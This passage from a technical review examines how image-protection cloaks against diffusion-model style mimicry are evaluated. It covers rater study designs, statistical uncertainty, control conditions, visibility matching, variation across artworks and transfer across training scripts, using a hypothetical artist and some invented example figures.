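| Stable Diffusion | Current | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
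| DALL-E-mega | Current | 31.9% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL-E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% | 5.8% | 97.1% |

With a cloak, artists' ratings and genre shift agree to within about three percentage points. They differ on DALL-E-mega without a cloak, where artists rated the protection successful in 31.9% of cases even though there was none, while genre shift was only 6.4%. Artists judge a clumsy picture in roughly the right genre to be a failed imitation, but CLIP still classifies it in that genre. Shan and colleagues give this as the reason for using genre shift only as a supplement to the artists' ratings. They used the ratings alone to test countermeasures, many of which lower picture quality.

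The cloaked result is higher on DALL-E-mega (97.4%) than on Stable Diffusion, but the cloak added 65.5 points on DALL-E-mega, compared with 89.7 on Stable Diffusion. The other 31.9 points on DALL-E-mega were due to the generator being weak even without the cloak.

Genre shift is also unreliable when picture quality is good. If a cloak made the model paint Oldfield's harbours in the style of another painter in her genre, her own style would be safe but the genre shift would be zero. Small values mean little, because CLIP misses the correct genre of 3.6% of real WikiArt works and 5.8% of real works from ArtStation, a site where digital artists show their portfolios. Picking three of the 40 labels at random would miss the correct one 92.5% of the time, so a picture ruined badly enough that CLIP can only guess would usually count as shifted, while moderate damage would go unnoticed.

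Genre shift and artists' judgement also disagreed in a test with random seeds. Shan and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt from a model trained on cloaked art and used CLIP to look for any that still belonged to the victim's genre. They found at least one in 4.3% of cases. These pictures count as successful imitations under genre shift, but more than 94.1% of the artists who saw them said that the protection had worked. Shan and colleagues observed that the pictures tended to be of low quality.

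### Choosing between two imitations

Hönig and colleagues had two objections to the rating design. Generators often fail to imitate an artist even from clean images, so rating only the cloaked result counts those failures as successes of the cloak. They also thought that people find it easier to pick the better of two imitations than to judge whether one is good enough.

In their study, a rater saw a gallery of the artist's real work and two generated pictures for the same prompt. One came from a model trained on cloaked images, in most cases after purification, and the other from a model trained on the originals. With ten prompts per artist and five raters per comparison, the success rate of the imitation is

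$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{10 \cdot 5} \sum_{p=1}^{10} \sum_{a=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{rater } a \text{ prefers the picture from cloaked training for prompt } p\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A low value is good for the defender. If a cloak ruins every imitation, raters always choose the other picture and the rate is 0%.

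If the cloak has no effect, the two models have learned the same thing, and their pictures differ only by chance. Because the order on the screen is also random, raters choose each model's picture half the time, whatever their taste. Parity is therefore 50%, and the rate should not go higher, since a cloak is not expected to improve an imitation. An attacker who reaches 45% has lost very little, and the figure does not mean that the imitation failed more often than it succeeded.

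Some rates exceed 50%, by chance or because the attacker had more attempts. Suppose an attacker produces four pictures by different methods, all as good as the undefended one, and enters only the best. A rater who ranks the five pictures consistently will rank one of the attacker's four first in 80% of cases, so the rate that corresponds to equal quality is 80%. Hönig and colleagues report "best-of-4" results of between 51% and 62%, and point out that the baseline had only one attempt, so these figures do not show that the imitations were as good as undefended ones.

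An even split between raters also doesn't show that either picture is a good imitation. If both models produce a harbour that looks nothing like Oldfield's, raters will split evenly and the cloak will seem to have failed. Hönig and colleagues therefore had raters separately grade the style of undefended imitations on a five-point scale. These imitations succeeded in just over 70% of cases.

Careless raters are a particular danger in this design because guessing pulls the result towards 50%, which makes a good cloak look worse than it is. If a share $g$ of the answers are guesses and the true rate is $r$, the tester observes a rate of $(1-g)\,r + g/2$. With a true rate of 10% and one answer in five guessed, the observed rate is 18%.

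Hönig and colleagues ran a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the answers were barely better than chance. They then added a training session, four warm-up questions before each judgement and 20 control pairs with an obvious answer. In half of the control pairs, one picture had added noise. In the others, an image model had turned one picture into something like a photograph, removing the artist's style. They kept only raters who got at least 80% of the controls right. Someone who guessed throughout would have about a 0.6% chance of passing, so the filter removes nearly all pure guessers. But the differences in the control pairs were so coarse that passing doesn't show a rater could distinguish two similar kinds of brushwork.

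### From ratings to a success rate

To compare their results with Glaze's, Hönig and colleagues converted the artists' ratings into the pairwise measure. They used rounded versions of the published figures, in which imitation from uncloaked art failed in a share $f = 4\%$ of cases and imitation from cloaked art succeeded in a share $s = 6\%$.

Now imagine a rater who compares one picture of each kind. If the uncloaked imitation succeeded and the cloaked one failed, the rater picks the uncloaked one. The cloaked picture can win only if the uncloaked imitation failed or the cloaked one succeeded, and the probability that at least one of these things happened is at most the sum of the two:

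$$\text{success rate} \le f + s = 4\% + 6\% = 10\%$$

The 10% is an upper limit, which the rate would reach only if the cloaked picture won every comparison in which both imitations succeeded or both failed. If raters choose either picture with equal probability in those cases, the rate is exactly $(f+s)/2$, or 5%. When a cloak does nothing, $s = 1-f$, so the same formula gives a rate of 50%.

The conversion assumes that a picture graded as a success always beats one graded as a failure, which is doubtful because the two studies define success differently. According to Shan and colleagues, their participants rated the success of the protection, and a badly damaged picture counted as successful protection even if the style survived. Hönig and colleagues asked about style separately and told raters to ignore quality. An artist might therefore grade a railway station in Oldfield's colours with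 a coarse weave over it as a failed imitation, and a clean but bland station from the undefended model as a success. A rater who follows the instruction to ignore quality might still prefer the station with the weave. The conversion also assumes that artists' judgements of four pictures at a time carry over to online workers' judgements of single pictures.

The 10% limit also applies only where undefended imitation almost never fails. For Glaze without any purification, Hönig and colleagues measured a success rate of 30.8% on the style question, three times the limit, and attributed the gap mainly to a different training script. But in their own check, undefended imitation failed in nearly 30% of cases. With $f$ at 30% and $s$ still at 6%, the upper limit would be 36% and the coin-toss value 18%. The measured 30.8% lies between them, so it contradicts Glaze's claim less clearly than the comparison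 with 10% suggests. Solving the coin-toss formula for $s$ gives about 32%. On that rough estimate, Glaze reduced successful imitation in this set-up from about 70% of cases to about a third, which is real protection but much less than the artists' ratings implied.

### What fifty judgements can establish

Ten prompts and five raters give 50 judgements per artist and question, so a single changed vote moves the success rate by two points. If the judgements are independent, the standard error near parity is

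$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 points. A 95% interval extends about 14 points on either side, and an artist with a measured rate of 40% could well be at parity.

The judgements are probably not independent. Hönig and colleagues put all the comparisons for one artist into a single task of about 90 minutes, which suggests that five people cast the 50 votes, ten each. Someone who dislikes a certain texture will dislike it in every picture. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9\rho}$. A modest correlation of 0.1 raises it from 7 to nearly 10 points.

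Votes on the same pair of pictures can be correlated too. If a model draws a horse with five legs, for example, all five raters will choose the other picture. If raters always agreed about a pair, the 50 votes would carry no more information than ten, and the standard error would be 16 points. Adding new pictures would then reduce the error much more than adding a sixth rater.

The uncertainty in an average over artists comes mostly from the differences between them. On the style question, the success rates for Glaze without purification ranged from 8% for one contemporary artist to 56% for another. Treating all 500 votes as independent gives a standard error of about 2 points for the mean of 30.8%, but the spread across the ten artists gives almost 5 points and a 95% interval from about 20% to 42%. Even this wider interval excludes both parity and the 10% derived from Glaze's ratings. However,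 the interval applies only to the mean, and the rate for an eleventh artist such as Oldfield could lie anywhere between 8% and 56%, or outside that range.

The Glaze study had more than a thousand participants and only four current artists, each with a particular style. That many raters can estimate the average rating of a given set of pictures quite precisely, but adding raters does not make up for the small number of artists.

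### One question or two

Hönig and colleagues asked raters about quality and style separately, and the answers can differ widely. When a model was fine-tuned on works by Alphonse Mucha protected with the Anti-DreamBooth cloak, without purification, raters preferred its pictures in 16% of comparisons on quality but 56% on style. The cloak made the pictures worse but left the style about as recognisable as before. Across all ten artists, the averages for this cloak were 11.6% on quality and 21.8% on style. The main results average the two questions, which hides cases like Mucha's.

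In *StyleGuard*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adopted the pairwise success rate to test their own cloak, but they asked raters in a single question to weigh style and quality together and pick the picture closer to the artist's samples. A low rate may therefore mean that the style has gone, that the pictures are noisy, or both. Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the cloak has damaged image quality. Because no later analysis can separate the two effects, an artist worried about recognisable imitations cannot tell from the rate whether the cloak worked.

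### Ranking several cloaks at once

A smaller design asks people to rank rival cloaks. *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports a 16-question online survey of 53 people, about 30% of whom used a phone. One part asked which cloaked images looked most natural, and the other asked which cloak protected best. First place earned five points and last place one, and the score is the average over all samples.

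Respondents rated SDS(−), the variant that lowers the denoising loss, best at protection with 4.34 points, followed by PhotoGuard (3.23), Mist (3.19), AdvDM (2.03) and the unprotected images (1.16). On FID, where a higher value is supposed to mean more damage, PhotoGuard and Mist also scored above AdvDM, and the unprotected images again came last, but SDS(−) scored below all three other cloaks. Its FID was between 206 and 232, depending on how strongly the model edited the image, compared with between 347 and 372 for Mist. Respondents apparently considered the blur that SDS(−) causes in the output better protection than the foreign pattern that Mist produces, though they were not asked why.

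The ranking does not apply to fine-tuning, because the respondents judged edits of single images. In their summary, Xue and colleagues give SDS(−) three stars out of three against this kind of editing but only one against textual inversion. When Park and colleagues tested the same cloak against fine-tuning, the likeness to the protected person even rose slightly. Ranks also lack a fixed scale. A cloak can come first because its rivals are poor, and adding another rival can change its score even if its pictures stay the same.

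### Artists or buyers as judges

Shan and colleagues argue that success in imitating a style is so subjective that only professional artists can judge it reliably, and that imitation harms artists most. But artists may see more than other viewers. Several participants said they could find differences between the imitations and the originals on close inspection, but doubted that the general public would notice them.

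That remark also supports the use of lay raters, because an imitation that an artist rejects may still sell if the public doesn't notice the differences. Hönig and colleagues argue that their lay raters are potential buyers of digital art, so an imitation that satisfies them can hurt an artist's business. However, these raters were paid $16 an hour to compare pictures, and a person who spends money on a print may look more carefully. Much professional work is also done on commission, and neither study recruited people such as art directors, who commission illustrations and have a trained eye but are not artists under threat.

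Shan and colleagues developed Glaze with artists who were campaigning against AI imitation and recruited participants through artists' professional networks, so some of the artists who rated the images may have wanted the tool to work. They did not approve of everything they saw, since their ratings were low for uncloaked art and a middling 41.0% for Fawkes. But their goodwill could still have raised the ratings of a cloak that leaves visible traces in the output.

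Hönig and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would have used artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the limits of existing protection tools. A few agreed that the imitations of their own style had succeeded, but they were too few for a statistical result. A panel of only willing artists would also have been biased, since artists who rely on a cloak have more reason to refuse than those who already doubt it.

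The two studies also differed in their training and their questions, so the raters alone may not explain their disagreement. To separate these causes, artists and lay buyers would have to answer the same questions about the same pairs of pictures, and neither study made that comparison.

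## Fair comparison: controls, rival cloaks, visibility and variation

In Hönig and colleagues' study, every rater saw an undefended imitation next to the cloaked one. An automated score also needs the undefended imitation as a reference, as well as the output of the base model without fine-tuning.

### The undefended control and the base model

The undefended control repeats the test of the cloak with the original images, keeping the training, prompts and random seeds the same. Its results represent one end of the scale, a cloak with no effect. The base model is given the same prompts without any fine-tuning, and its results represent the other end, an attacker who has learned nothing from the files he downloaded.

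The base model matters most as a reference when the artist is well known. Shan and colleagues describe how an untouched model can imitate Greg Rutkowski's style fairly well when prompted with his name, because its training data contain many of his works captioned with it. An attacker therefore doesn't need to fine-tune the model to imitate him, and cloaking his next painting cannot change that.

Many comparisons include only the undefended control. The result tables of Ye and colleagues and Park and colleagues have no row for the base model. On paintings, Park and colleagues' cloak lowers CSD from 0.379 to 0.156, but without a base-model score, a reader can't tell whether 0.156 is what the model would score without fine-tuning or a sign of wrecked pictures.

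### A score between the two ends

Kang and colleagues measured both ends and placed each cloak between them. Let $S_o$ be the average similarity to the artwork after fine-tuning on the original, $S_p$ the similarity after fine-tuning on the cloaked copy, and $S_b$ the similarity of the base model's pictures. The protection score of artwork $x$ under a cloak $r$ is

$$s(x,r) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{S_o - S_p}{S_o - S_b}\right)$$

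where clipping turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Suppose the undefended imitation of one of Marta Oldfield's gouaches scores 0.70, the imitation from the cloaked copy 0.50 and the base model 0.30. Fine-tuning on the original added 0.40 to the similarity, the cloak took away 0.20 of that, and the protection score is 0.5.

For picture quality, Kang and colleagues set the far end of the scale at zero quality instead of the base model, so the score is $(Q_o - Q_p)/Q_o$, where $Q$ is CLIP-IQA. If $Q$ falls from 0.80 to 0.64, the score is 0.2. The style score uses a different scale, so a 0.5 on one does not correspond to a 0.5 on the other.

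The style score becomes unreliable when the base model already knows the style. Take a famous painter whom the test prompts mention by name, with a base-model similarity of 0.60 and an undefended similarity of 0.62. If the cloaked imitation scores 0.61, the protection score is again 0.5. But another training run could easily give 0.62 or 0.60, and the score would then be 0 or 1. If each of the three averages carries an independent error of size $\sigma$, the error of the score is approximately

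$$\sigma_s \approx \frac{\sigma}{S_o - S_b}\sqrt{1 + (1-s)^2 + s^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, this is 0.03 for Oldfield's gouache and about 0.6 for the famous painter, which is more than half the scale. A tester should either leave out such artworks or report the three similarities separately.

Kang and colleagues reduce this problem by using an invented word for the style in their prompts, so the prompts don't identify the artist to the base model. But a perfect score of 1 then means only that the imitation is no better than what the base model produces from a meaningless word, and anyone may still be able to imitate a famous painter with that score by typing his name.

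Clipping negative scores to 0 can make a useless cloak appear to work. If the cloak's measured scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipping raises their average to 0.08. It also hides cloaks that make an imitation better, because they get the same 0 as cloaks that do nothing.

Dividing by $S_o - S_b$ should keep a poor undefended imitation from being counted as protection. To check this, Kang and colleagues split the artworks into four groups by how much of the style undefended fine-tuning had learned. The groups' average scores differed by at most 0.09, and the group whose style the model had learned least was never the best protected. This rules out a large bias, but not the extra noise in individual scores.

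### What a pass means

Judging a cloak by its score still requires a pass mark. The panel that set the 50% marks, such as 0.40 for CSD, also chose the score on each metric at which about 80% of the imitations had lost the style or become too distorted to use. The median choices were 0.65 for CSD, 0.70 for ArtSim and 0.40 for CLIP-IQA.

The lower mark, a CSD score of 0.40, is lenient. About half of the pictures still work as imitations at that score, so an attacker who generates 20 can expect about ten usable ones. At 0.65 he can expect four. Either mark may satisfy an artist who fears a flood of cheap copies, but neither offers much reassurance to one who fears a single convincing forgery.

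The choice of mark changes the result considerably. When Kang and colleagues gave every artwork the same cloak at the same strength (average LPIPS 0.15), 17.8% fell short of the 0.40 mark. With more visible cloaks (average LPIPS 0.20), 34.5% fell short of the 0.65 mark. The raters disagreed by almost as much as the gap between the two marks, since the strictest put the 50% point for CSD at 0.60.

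### Random noise as a control

Comparing cloaked images only with uncloaked ones does not show whether an effect comes from the cloak's computed pattern or would come from any disturbance of the same size. A model fine-tuned on grainy pictures may produce grainy imitations, whatever caused the grain. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size in place of the cloak can check for this.

Ye and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues all omit this control. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (2023) does use random noise, at 16/255, but adds it to images that are already cloaked, to test whether the protection survives. This does not measure how much the noise would achieve alone.

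The closest thing to a proper noise control comes from research on image editing. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that edits of cloaked photographs followed the text prompt more closely than edits of clean ones. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 out of 255 brightness levels had the same effect in every configuration, so the effect did not depend on the cloak's computed pattern. This shows that an effect that seems to come from a cloak can have a much simpler cause. The experiment doesn't show that random noise protects a style, because it involved no fine-tuning and measured agreement with the prompt.

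Giving noise the same pixel limit as a cloak does not make it a fair control. At a limit of 12/255, noise that moves every pixel by the full amount, up or down at random, has a PSNR of 26.5 decibels against the original, and noise spread evenly between the two limits has 31.3. Both would disturb the picture more than the cloaks that Park and colleagues tested at 12/255, which have PSNRs between 33.6 and 35.6 on faces because they leave many pixels well inside the limit. The Gaussian noise in the editing study corresponds to about 34.2 decibels and would be a much closer match.

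### Equal strength and equal visibility

The same difficulty affects comparisons between cloaks. A change that disappears in foliage can stand out in a clear sky, so testers usually compare cloaks by LPIPS as well as by strength. LPIPS runs the original $x$ and the cloaked image $\tilde{x}$ through a pretrained image network and compares the activations at several layers:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\tilde{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{\tilde{y}}^{\,l}_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

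Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the normalised activation of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and human judgements of similarity determine the weights $w_l$. Identical images score 0. Because LPIPS averages over the whole picture, it gives a blemish on a face no more weight than one in a hedge. Evaluators should also ask artists whether the changes are acceptable. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, 92% of artists found Glaze's changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and Glaze's standard limit is an LPIPS of only 0.05.

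Ye and colleagues applied different cloaks to the same faces at a strength of 4/255. The average LPIPS ranged from 0.064 for MetaCloak to 0.121 for ASPL, the alternating version of Anti-DreamBooth. A table comparing their protection at equal strength therefore includes one cloak that is almost twice as visible as another.

The gap can be wider when each cloak runs at its own standard setting. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) compares the cloak it introduces, also called StyleProtect, with five rivals on works by 30 well-known artists. The cloak attacks only the denoiser's most style-sensitive attention layers. CAAT, one of the rivals, also works through the attention layers. The table includes two weaker settings of StyleProtect and is ordered by visibility.

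| Cloak | LPIPS | CSD of the imitations (lower = better protected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.28 |
| Glaze | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| StyleProtect, strength 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| StyleProtect, strength 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| CAAT | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Mist | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| StyleProtect, strength 0.10 (standard) | 0.26 | 0.23 |

At its standard setting, StyleProtect has the lowest CSD, well below Glaze's, but its LPIPS is more than four times as high. When Tang and colleagues reduced StyleProtect's strength until its LPIPS was 0.14, it no longer had a lower CSD than Anti-DreamBooth. Mist is as visible as the standard version of StyleProtect, and its CSD is only 0.01 higher. The whole comparison uses one fixed random seed.

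The control is a bigger worry, because four of the five rival cloaks have a higher CSD than no cloak at all, which would mean that they helped the imitator. They may have, but it seems more likely that the undefended model imitated unusually badly in this experiment. A row for the base model would have shown whether the undefended model had learned the styles at all.

Default settings can handicap a rival cloak in less obvious ways. Tang and colleagues computed StyleProtect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave the attacker the same version. According to Park and colleagues, the official Anti-DreamBooth scripts use version 2.1. If Tang and colleagues kept that default, Anti-DreamBooth's cloaks, unlike StyleProtect's, were computed on a different version from the one the attacker used.

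Testing all cloaks under the same settings can also put some at a disadvantage. *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) gives all cloaks the same noise budget and limits any DreamBooth training during cloaking to ten steps. The limit does not affect AdvDM, which trains no surrogate, but may weaken Anti-DreamBooth, which depends on one. In the same study, both cloaks beat the undefended control on faces when the test prompt was the one used in training, but neither was consistently better than no defence on nine other prompts. A tester who uses only the training prompt could therefore rank the cloaks correctly but overstate how well each one protects a user.

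### A ranking that changes with strength

Ye and colleagues conclude that SimAC dominates at 4/255 and that MetaCloak leads on most quality measures at 16/255. Two scores from their test on faces reflect this change. One is CLIP-IQAC, which measures how well the pictures match the prompt, and a low value indicates damage.

| Strength | FID, SimAC | FID, MetaCloak | CLIP-IQAC, SimAC | CLIP-IQAC, MetaCloak |
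|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 323.9 | 274.5 | −0.329 | −0.116 |
| 8/255 | 356.5 | 372.6 | −0.414 | −0.385 |
| 12/255 | 376.9 | 429.4 | −0.439 | −0.466 |
| 16/255 | 392.9 | 448.9 | −0.443 | −0.523 |

SimAC has most of its effect at the lowest strength and improves little as strength increases, while MetaCloak has almost no effect at first but keeps improving. MetaCloak overtakes SimAC at 8/255 on FID and at 12/255 on CLIP-IQAC. Testing at only one strength can therefore lead readers who use another strength to choose the less effective cloak.

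However, "most measures" overstates MetaCloak's results. In the detailed results, SimAC is best on five of the eight scores at 4/255. At 16/255, MetaCloak is best on three, more than any other cloak but fewer than half. Compared directly with MetaCloak, SimAC does better on all eight scores at the lowest strength and on four at the highest.

Ye and colleagues describe SimAC as consistently the least visible cloak by LPIPS, but in their table for 4/255 it ranks sixth of eight, at 0.089 compared with MetaCloak's 0.064. Some of SimAC's early lead may therefore come from a more visible change. At 16/255 MetaCloak is the more visible of the two, at 0.444 compared with 0.389, so some of its late gains may come from visibility too.

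### One new cloak and nine rivals

Park and colleagues took more care over visibility. Their cloak, PDM, comes from a diffusion model that they first trained to copy the results of a slow optimiser and then trained further on the optimiser's objective. The model produces a cloak for a new image in about one second. They compared PDM with nine rivals on 20 people and 20 artists, with four images each. For the eight rivals that optimise each image separately, they used the official code and changed only two settings, setting the strength to 12/255 and the surrogate to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attacker's model. They ran the ninth, RID, with its released weights.

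At full strength, PDM was also the most visible cloak on faces, so Park and colleagues scaled its perturbation down and tested it again. The table compares both versions with the three strongest rivals on faces. FSS is the adjusted likeness score that counts pictures without a detected face as failures.

| Cloak | LPIPS, faces | FSS (lower = better protected) | LPIPS, paintings | CSD (lower = better protected) |
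|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.443 | 0 | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.254 |
| Mist | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| ACE | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.107 | 0.329 |
| PDM | 0.244 | 0.061 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| PDM, scaled down | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.207 |

On faces, the scaled-down PDM is less visible than eight of the nine rivals and protects better than all of them. The only less visible one, SDS(−), protects worse than no cloak. The rivals therefore need no adjustment for a fair comparison on faces, at least with visibility measured by LPIPS. On paintings, four rivals are slightly less visible than the scaled-down PDM, including PhotoGuard and Mist, which come closest to it in protection. Extending the line through PDM's two results to PhotoGuard's LPIPS of 0.115 gives a CSD of about 0.22, still below PhotoGuard's 0.254. PDM would therefore probably still protect better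 at that LPIPS, but Park and colleagues did not measure it there.

PDM was trained on 10,000 images from the same two collections as the test images, though from other people and with the test artists left out. This gave it an advantage over the optimisers, but the advantage explains little of the result, because the slow optimiser, which needs no training images, did nearly as well with the same objective. RID's weights come from training on faces alone, so its near-zero effect on paintings is no evidence against the method.

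The comparison covers only one cloak strength, 12/255, and the paper's own data show that rankings can change with strength. Park and colleagues tested two versions of their objective in the same optimiser. On paintings, the version they rejected did slightly better at 2/255 (a CSD of 0.397 compared with 0.428) and the two were level at 4/255, but the version they chose did much better at 12/255 (0.157 compared with 0.315). PDM's lead at 12/255 may therefore not hold for an artist who accepts only a very faint cloak.

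The results are also averages with no measure of spread. Some of the later experiments use only the first ten subjects of each kind, and this alone changes the undefended control from 0.443 to 0.406 on faces and from 0.379 to 0.414 on paintings. PDM's lead is larger than these shifts, but the differences among the weaker cloaks often aren't.

### What an average over artworks hides

Kang and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much results vary between artworks. It contains 200 artworks from WikiArt and 100 from two collections that include modern digital art. They cloaked each artwork with six methods (AdvDM, PhotoGuard, ACE, SDS(−), StyleProtect and StyleGuard) at nine strengths from 2/255 to 18/255. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each cloaked copy to imitate that artwork, producing 16,200 models. For 100 of the artworks, they repeated the training with different random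 seeds to separate real differences between artworks from chance.

Under the same cloak at the same strength, scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between seeds, depending on the measure. Artworks varied more than seeds in all 162 combinations of cloak, strength and measure. These ratios slightly overstate the differences between artworks, because scores from single runs also include seed noise. For CSD, at a typical strength, the standard deviation was 0.230 across artworks and 0.121 across seeds. Subtracting the seed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.196 for the artworks themselves, which is 1.6 times that of the seeds instead of 1.9.

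Seed noise alone can change the result of a test. A gouache with a true CSD score of 0.45 will fall below the 0.40 mark in about a third of test runs, so an artist who fine-tunes only one model to check her cloak has weak evidence of whether it works.

Differences in visibility explain some of the spread in protection scores across artworks, but not most of it. A cloak shows more on flat areas than on busy ones, so Kang and colleagues estimated each artwork's score at an LPIPS of 0.10. This reduced the spread by only 10 to 19%, or 20 to 35% when measured as variance. Among pairs of artworks with the same LPIPS and similar texture, 10 to 26% still differed by more than 0.3 in protection score, while seed noise would produce such a gap in at most 0.8% of pairs. Under SDS(−), one matched pair scored 0.95 and 0.02.

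Artworks that are hard to protect with one cloak tend to be hard to protect with the others. Kang and colleagues divided the artworks into four groups by their average score under five of the cloaks, then compared the groups' scores under the sixth. The groups almost always kept their order. The exception was SDS(−) on CSD, where all four groups scored nearly the same. They also subtracted the average score for each combination of cloak and strength and looked for a common pattern in what remained. A single pattern accounted for about half of the remaining variation. Neighbouring strengths of one cloak are bound to give similar scores, but the share was still 56 to 63% across the six cloaks at a fixed strength. It would be roughly a quarter for six unrelated sets of scores.

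Detailed texture makes an artwork harder to protect. The average CSD score was 0.17 lower for the quarter of artworks with the most complex texture than for the quarter with the simplest. Artworks from OmniStyle, which has more flat designs and modern digital art, also scored lower on average than WikiArt's paintings (0.478 versus 0.567), and texture did not explain the difference. Many cloak studies test on WikiArt, so they may overstate how well cloaks protect the living digital artists who are most likely to use them.

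Averaging over an artist's whole output doesn't remove the variation in scores. When Kang and colleagues trained each model on four or five works by the same artist, scores varied about as much between these small portfolios as between single artworks.

### False passes

A tool that relies on averages gives every user the same forecast. Kang and colleagues call a forecast a false pass when it puts an artwork at or above the pass mark but the measured score falls below that mark. This is the most harmful kind of error, because the artist then publishes the work believing it is safe. The table gives the share of predicted passes that were false, using the 50% marks.

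| Basis of the forecast | Cost (one fine-tuning run = 1) | CSD | ArtSim | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the cloak at that strength | 0 | 19.2% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| Predictor | 0.12 | 12.8% | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| One actual fine-tuning run | 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The predictor is a set of regression trees that estimates the score without training an imitator. Its inputs describe the artwork's texture and colour, how the cloaking computation progressed, and how unmodified models respond to the cloaked image. On CSD, the average produces more false passes than a real test run, and the predictor removes roughly two thirds of that excess. A real test run also produces some false passes, because a cloak that passes with one seed can fail with another.

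Kang and colleagues then used a version of the predictor to choose a cloak and a strength for each artwork, a method they call PATINA. At an average LPIPS of 0.15, 17.8% of artworks failed to reach the CSD mark when all had the same cloak, compared with 3.8% under PATINA. Among the hardest quarter of artworks, the failure rate fell from 48.4% to 3.0%. The overall rate for the single cloak therefore understated how often it failed on the hardest artworks.

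These gains depend on the measure that guided the choice. When PATINA chose by CSD, 96.2% of artworks passed on CSD, compared with 56.3% when it chose by CLIP-IQA at the same visibility. Developers can give their own cloak a similar advantage in any comparison if they tune it on the measure they later report but run the rivals as published. Testers can guard against this by trying the same number of settings for each cloak and scoring the winning settings on a measure not used in the tuning.

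### Beside the mean

Kang and colleagues recommend that evaluations report the distribution over artworks and the variation across seeds as well as the average. Suppose a tester does this for Oldfield's 18 gouaches, training on each one separately with three seeds, and adds a noise control as visible as the cloak. All numbers here are invented.

| Training image | Average LPIPS | Average protection score (CSD) | Gouaches below 0.40 | Standard deviation across seeds |
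|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.12 | 17 of 18 | 0.11 |
| Cloak A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 5 of 18 | 0.12 |
| Cloak B | 0.18 | 0.61 | 4 of 18 | 0.12 |

Cloak A scores 0.43 higher than noise of the same visibility, so most of its effect comes from the computed pattern. Cloak B has the higher average, but it is almost twice as visible, so the tester would have to rerun it at an LPIPS of 0.10 to find out whether it is the better cloak.

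The lead of 0.06 is also small for 18 gouaches. If scores vary between gouaches with a standard deviation of 0.2, comparing the two averages as if they came from different pictures gives a standard error of 0.067. Subtracting one cloak's score from the other's for each gouache and averaging the differences is better, because the same gouaches tend to be difficult for both cloaks. If the two cloaks' scores have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to about 0.037, but the lead could still be due to chance.

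For Oldfield, the useful part of the result is the list of five gouaches that cloak A fails to protect. She could cloak those more strongly, show them only at low resolution, or keep them off her website.

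## Whether protection carries over to other training set-ups and models

Marta Oldfield computes her cloak on one surrogate model, but an attacker may train any model with any script. Protection transfers if it survives when the attacker's model or training set-up differs from the one she used and he isn't trying to defeat the cloak. He may never have heard of cloaks, and may use a script because a friend recommended it or a newer generator because it draws hands better.

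The same step can be a test of transfer or a deliberate attack, depending on the attacker's reason for taking it. A model designed for larger pictures needs larger training images, so many scripts enlarge Oldfield's files automatically. If this weakens the cloak, the cloak has failed to transfer, but an attacker who enlarges the files in order to weaken the cloak is purifying them. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image editing, where ordinary processing can weaken a cloak without the user intending it.

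Which result matters to Oldfield also depends on how the attacker chooses a training script. Suppose her cloak has a protection score of 0.7 under four common scripts and 0.1 under a fifth. Her protection averages 0.58 against attackers who pick one of the five at random, but it is only 0.1 against an attacker who tries all five and keeps the best imitation.

### A different training script

The smallest change is a different script for the same kind of fine-tuning. Hönig and colleagues noticed its effect by accident when Glaze performed much worse in their preliminary experiments than its developers had claimed, even though nobody had yet tried to circumvent it. The developers then shared their script, which used a different software library, base model and training settings.

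For the full study, Hönig and colleagues cloaked the art with Glaze 1.1.1 and used an off-the-shelf script for Stable Diffusion 2.1, chosen without regard to any cloak. They report that, for style, raters preferred about 30% of the resulting pictures to the undefended control, compared with the 10% ceiling they had derived from Glaze's original evaluation. The rate for quality was 22.2%, and the average of the two was 26.5%.

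Glaze protected the five contemporary artists better than the five historical ones. The imitations' success rate, averaged over both questions, was 20.8% for the contemporary group and 32.2% for the historical group. With only five artists per group, the difference could be due to chance, but it is still a reason for Oldfield not to apply the overall figure to herself.

Against the same script, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth allowed average success rates of only 14.2% and 16.7%, so an unfamiliar script weakens some cloaks more than others. Hönig and colleagues ran each tool at its most protective settings without matching how visible the changes to the images were, so these figures do not show which method transfers best.

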